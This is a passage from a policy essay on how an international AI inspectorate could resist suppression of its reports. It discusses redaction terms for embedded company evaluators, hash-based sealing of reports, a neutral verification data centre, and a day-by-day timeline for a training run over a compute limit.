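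A powerful state could also put pressure on the reviewers. If each of three reviewers had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, and they decided independently, a majority would give in about 3 per cent of the time. If their governments all depended on the same ally, the panel would be little harder to pressure than a single reviewer. The inspectorate could wait until the report was finished and then draw the panel by lot from a list the Parties had approved, so that nobody knew beforehand whom to approach.

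The head could avoid the deadline by never calling the report finished, as in the dispute over the IAEA's analysis of Iran. The deadline should therefore be counted from the day the inspectors leave the site. If they had not completed a report within, say, 14 days, software would notify every Party that it was overdue. Inspectors who needed more time could report that they had reached no conclusion and explain what they were still checking. The deadline might lead to some hasty reports, but the other Parties would at least know that a report was due.

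### What evaluators inside AI companies may publish

AI companies and their outside evaluators are already arguing over redactions. In September 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices might take trade secrets to rivals.

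Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish its results. Anthropic said it could not release all the relevant information itself because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов quotes the main publication terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

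A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce details its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company veto publication? | No | Not in general, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
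| What can the company redact? | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What can the evaluator say about redactions? | Whether it thinks they are justified, without revealing their content | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

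The ban on results about internal models is the most serious restriction in the table. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, and an AI inspectorate would need to report on that model. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them. The committee also hears disputes over access and redactions that OpenAI's executives have not settled. This is a useful check, but the committee belongs to the organisation under examination, and a state accused of a violation should not supply the panel that reviews its redactions.

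OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised something close to "employee-like" access, but Transluce does not describe its access that way. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start one.

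A company can remove much of a report's evidence even when it has no veto, as METR found at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, a much broader right than the one announced in October. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers.

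This could be sincere and still leave readers unable to judge the conclusions. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can also show how risky a model is. The overlap would be large for a rule about what a model can do. It should be smaller for a limit on training runs, because inspectors can establish the number of operations without describing what the developer learned from them.

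### Counting redactions and delays

An inspectorate could publish a short record with each report, stating how many redactions the state requested, how many the reviewers granted, the grounds for each, and the number of days of any delay. Over several years, the Parties could see whether reviewers treated powerful states more leniently. If reviewers granted 60 per cent of one state's requests and 15 per cent of everyone else's, the difference would have to be explained.

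A low count of redactions can be misleading, however. Removing one figure may damage an argument more than removing 40 names. Authors can also leave out whatever they expect the state to object to, so that there is nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found no specific redactions requested by Anthropic in the company's risk report of February 2026. But METR had assessed the report using non-public evidence, some of it from an earlier review for which it had seen five passages missing from the public version of another Anthropic report. The February report's redaction count would have been zero, although its readers could not see everything that METR had seen.

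METR takes a better approach by telling readers whether redacted information mattered to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that such information did not matter, except where noted. The November assessment of Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI as essential to the deal. An AI inspectorate could be required to state whether each conclusion depends on evidence that readers cannot see. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

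Someone who has seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can say more about the redactions. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both versions of a draft report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, and METR discussed the redactions in its review. A redaction panel would do something close to this, but it would also need the power to decide what to redact.

Keeping the earlier version available also helps. When Anthropic planned to revise its risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) published its original review beside an updated one, with a list of the differences. Readers could still see METR's criticism that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR did this voluntarily, but an inspectorate under pressure might not, so the other Parties need a way to detect unannounced changes.

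### Sealing a report before its release

If North Korea agreed to declare all its nuclear sites, it would be giving the United States a list of targets before knowing whether the talks would succeed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes that North Korea fix the contents of its whole declaration at the start but reveal them one site at a time.

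Their method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work back from the code to the file or find two files that share a code. The escrow works as follows:

1. North Korea divides its map into a grid of 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and writes an entry for each point. About 100 to 200 entries describe real sites, and the rest record that nothing is there.
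2. It adds two random numbers to each entry, one of its own and one supplied by the other side. Its own number prevents guessing. Without it, the United States could compute the code for "nothing here" and see which entries matched. The other side's number proves that North Korea wrote the entry after receiving it.
3. It computes a code for each entry, joins the codes in pairs and computes a code for each pair, and repeats this until a single code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree.
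4. It publishes the final code and keeps everything else secret.
5. When the talks have advanced far enough, it reveals one entry along with the few other codes needed to recompute the final one. If the result matches the published code, the entry was in the original declaration.
6. Inspectors visit the site and check that the entry is true.

If there are only four entries, with codes a, b, c and d, and H is the hash function, the pairs give p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d), and the published code is r = H(p, q). To reveal the fourth entry, North Korea hands over the entry's text along with c and p. The United States computes d from the text, then q from c and d, then r from p and q. It learns nothing about the other three entries except c and p. The full grid needs 18 such steps, so if each code is 256 bits long, the extra codes for one site take up 576 bytes.

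An entry can also contain the code of a second, more sensitive document, such as a list of the warheads at a site. North Korea would reveal that document just before the inspection. If the United States suspects a site that North Korea has not yet revealed, it can ask to see the entry for the site's coordinates. If the site is listed, inspectors can wait their turn. If the entry records that nothing is there, the United States can demand a special inspection, so leaving a site out is risky for North Korea.

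An AI inspectorate could seal its reports in the same way, with paragraphs instead of places. Every Party would receive a report's final code on the day the inspectors finished it. When the report came out, the inspectorate would supply the text of the released paragraphs and the codes of any redacted ones. Each Party could then confirm that the released paragraphs were unaltered and count the redacted ones. If an official had changed "probable undeclared training run" to "discrepancy in the registry", the final code would no longer match the one the Parties had received. The codes would also need random numbers, because a Party could otherwise guess a short redacted conclusion by computing the codes for "exceeded" and "not exceeded".

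If the head of the Secretariat refused to release the report, the other Parties could use the code to show that some document existed, but could not read it. To prevent this, the inspectorate could send every Party an encrypted copy on the same day and divide each paragraph's key among five custodians in different countries, any three of whom could open it. If each custodian independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to withhold their share of the key, the chance that at least three would do so, leaving the paragraph locked, would be just under 1 per cent. Three dishonest custodians could also open the report early or expose a redacted paragraph, so the Parties would have to choose custodians as carefully as reviewers.

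Sealing a report does not make it true, either. If the World Bank had published a code for *Doing Business 2018* on the day of its release, the code would have matched the altered ranking. In the North Korean scheme, inspections, not codes, establish whether an entry is correct. The inspectorate would also have to seal its drafts, as suggested earlier, to expose changes made before a report was finished.

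A dishonest author might also try to prepare two reports with the same code, one harsh and one mild, and decide later which to release. Researchers have already produced two different PDF files with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function. With a sound 256-bit function, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts, which is infeasible. But somebody may discover a shortcut, as happened with SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions so that the seal holds as long as one of them remains sound.

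### A data centre that neither side can look into

Somebody still has to read the secrets to write a sealed report. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which computers check the data and people on both sides see only the result. It depends on a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together.

A developer's data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the code, the data and the model as it runs. The developer later sends the underlying material to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Computers there confirm that the material matches the commitments, so the developer cannot substitute something harmless. They then run the other side's test on it. For a limit on training runs, the test could add up the operations in each run and check whether any total exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Both governments would receive the result, but neither the logs nor the model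 would leave the centre.

Harack and colleagues suggest two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a computation on private data and see only the result. Some leading AI chips already have this feature, so governments could introduce it fairly quickly for part of the world's AI chips. But they would have to trust the chips' makers, since nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The second way is to add network devices that would commit to all the traffic passing through them. These could be simple enough for rivals to manufacture together in older factories. Devices of this general kind might take only months to develop, but the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are unknown. Governments could run both systems side by side, so that a hidden flaw in one would not defeat the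 whole scheme.

Harack and colleagues say more research is needed to produce a realistic plan for a neutral centre that could keep politically sensitive data safe from every actor. The centre would hold several countries' most valuable models, so intelligence services would have strong reasons to attack it. Harack and colleagues think a robust system is possible within a few years if the major states make a serious effort.

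The centre would make some kinds of suppression harder. Nobody would write a draft that an official could soften, and the computers could sign the answer and send it to every Party at once. Pressure would probably shift to the design of the test. A government might argue, for instance, that a developer who pauses a run and resumes it a week later has carried out two runs, each below the limit. The Parties would have to settle such definitions before the first test, while nobody knows whom they will help.

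The side testing a model for dangerous capabilities may want to keep its tests secret so that developers cannot train the model specifically to pass. But the developer then has to worry that the other side will use a secret test to smuggle out part of the model in the results. Harack and colleagues propose "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its owner claims, though they accept that these checks may never be perfect. A simple limit on training runs avoids the problem, because both sides can read the test for compliance beforehand.

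The centre can also check only what it receives. A run on undeclared chips would produce no commitments, and an ambiguous result might still need a human decision. Both cases would still require inspectors and intelligence.

### A run three times the limit, day by day

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for nine days and uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP, against a limit of 10^24. This is the same run as in the earlier calculation, which an outsider could reconstruct from a power meter. The total passes the limit near the end of day 3. Inspectors visit on day 12 and finish their report on day 16. The table shows how the news spreads under three release rules, using the example deadlines above.

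| Day | Discretionary release | Full automatic release | Timed release with a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: run passes the limit | The Secretariat has the meter readings. A supervisor can ignore them. | Every Party has the readings and may suspect a violation. The host can cut the meters, but everyone would notice. | The Secretariat has the readings. A supervisor can ignore them for now. |
| 9: run ends | The host and the developer know. Others depend on their own intelligence. | Every Party can estimate the run's size but cannot be sure it was a single run. | As under discretionary release. |
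| 12: inspection | The inspectors read the logs. Their superiors can ask for more checks. | The logs go to every Party. Nobody can call them back. | The inspectors read the logs on site. The 14-day clock starts. |
| 16: report finished | The head and senior staff know the conclusion. The head can hold or soften the report. | Every Party receives the full report. Nobody can stop it. | The host and the reviewers read the report. Every Party receives its code and an encrypted copy. |
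| 18 | The head may have told the host. The other Parties know nothing. | Governments argue over the evidence. Rivals study the developer's methods. | Every Party receives the minimal finding and the host's comments. |
| 21 | The host asks for another meeting. | The argument continues. | The host's time to request redactions ends. |
| 26 | The head can still wait. | The argument continues. | Every Party can read the report, minus approved redactions. Only three custodians acting together could stop it. |

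Full automatic release is the only one of the three that could warn other governments while the run was still going, giving them about six days to demand that the developer stop. But the readings on day 3 would look much the same if the developer had done three separate runs, each just below the limit. That might be legal, so a government that accused the host based on the readings could be wrong. Timed release could provide a similar warning if software compared the readings with the registry daily instead of monthly and alerted all Parties when the unexplained work at a site passed the limit. The Parties would receive a single number, not the readings.

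Timed release would leave ten days between the end of the inspectors' work and the release of their evidence. The first run took nine days, so the same chips could complete a second violation as large in that time. The minimal finding on day 18 reduces this risk because other governments can respond before they have the full report. Inspectors could also stay at the site until the report was out. Under discretionary release, the developer might have much longer because nothing obliges the head to act.

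Suppose the inspectors are mistaken, and the logs show three permitted runs. Under discretionary release, the head could correct the report quietly without harming anyone. Full automatic release would send the accusation and the logs to every Party, and the host would have to defend itself while its rivals read its developer's secrets. Under timed release, the host would have 48 hours to point out the mistake before the minimal finding went out. The inspectors could then attach a correction to the finding, but they could not secretly replace the sealed report. If the host had forced them to change a correct conclusion, the original would still come out on day 26.

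That protection begins only on day 16. Before then, a supervisor could decide not to send inspectors, or persuade them to describe the run as a fault in the records. Under full automatic release, the other Parties would already have the readings and could ask why nobody had investigated. Timed release gives them no such evidence unless the daily comparison of readings with the registry is also compulsory.
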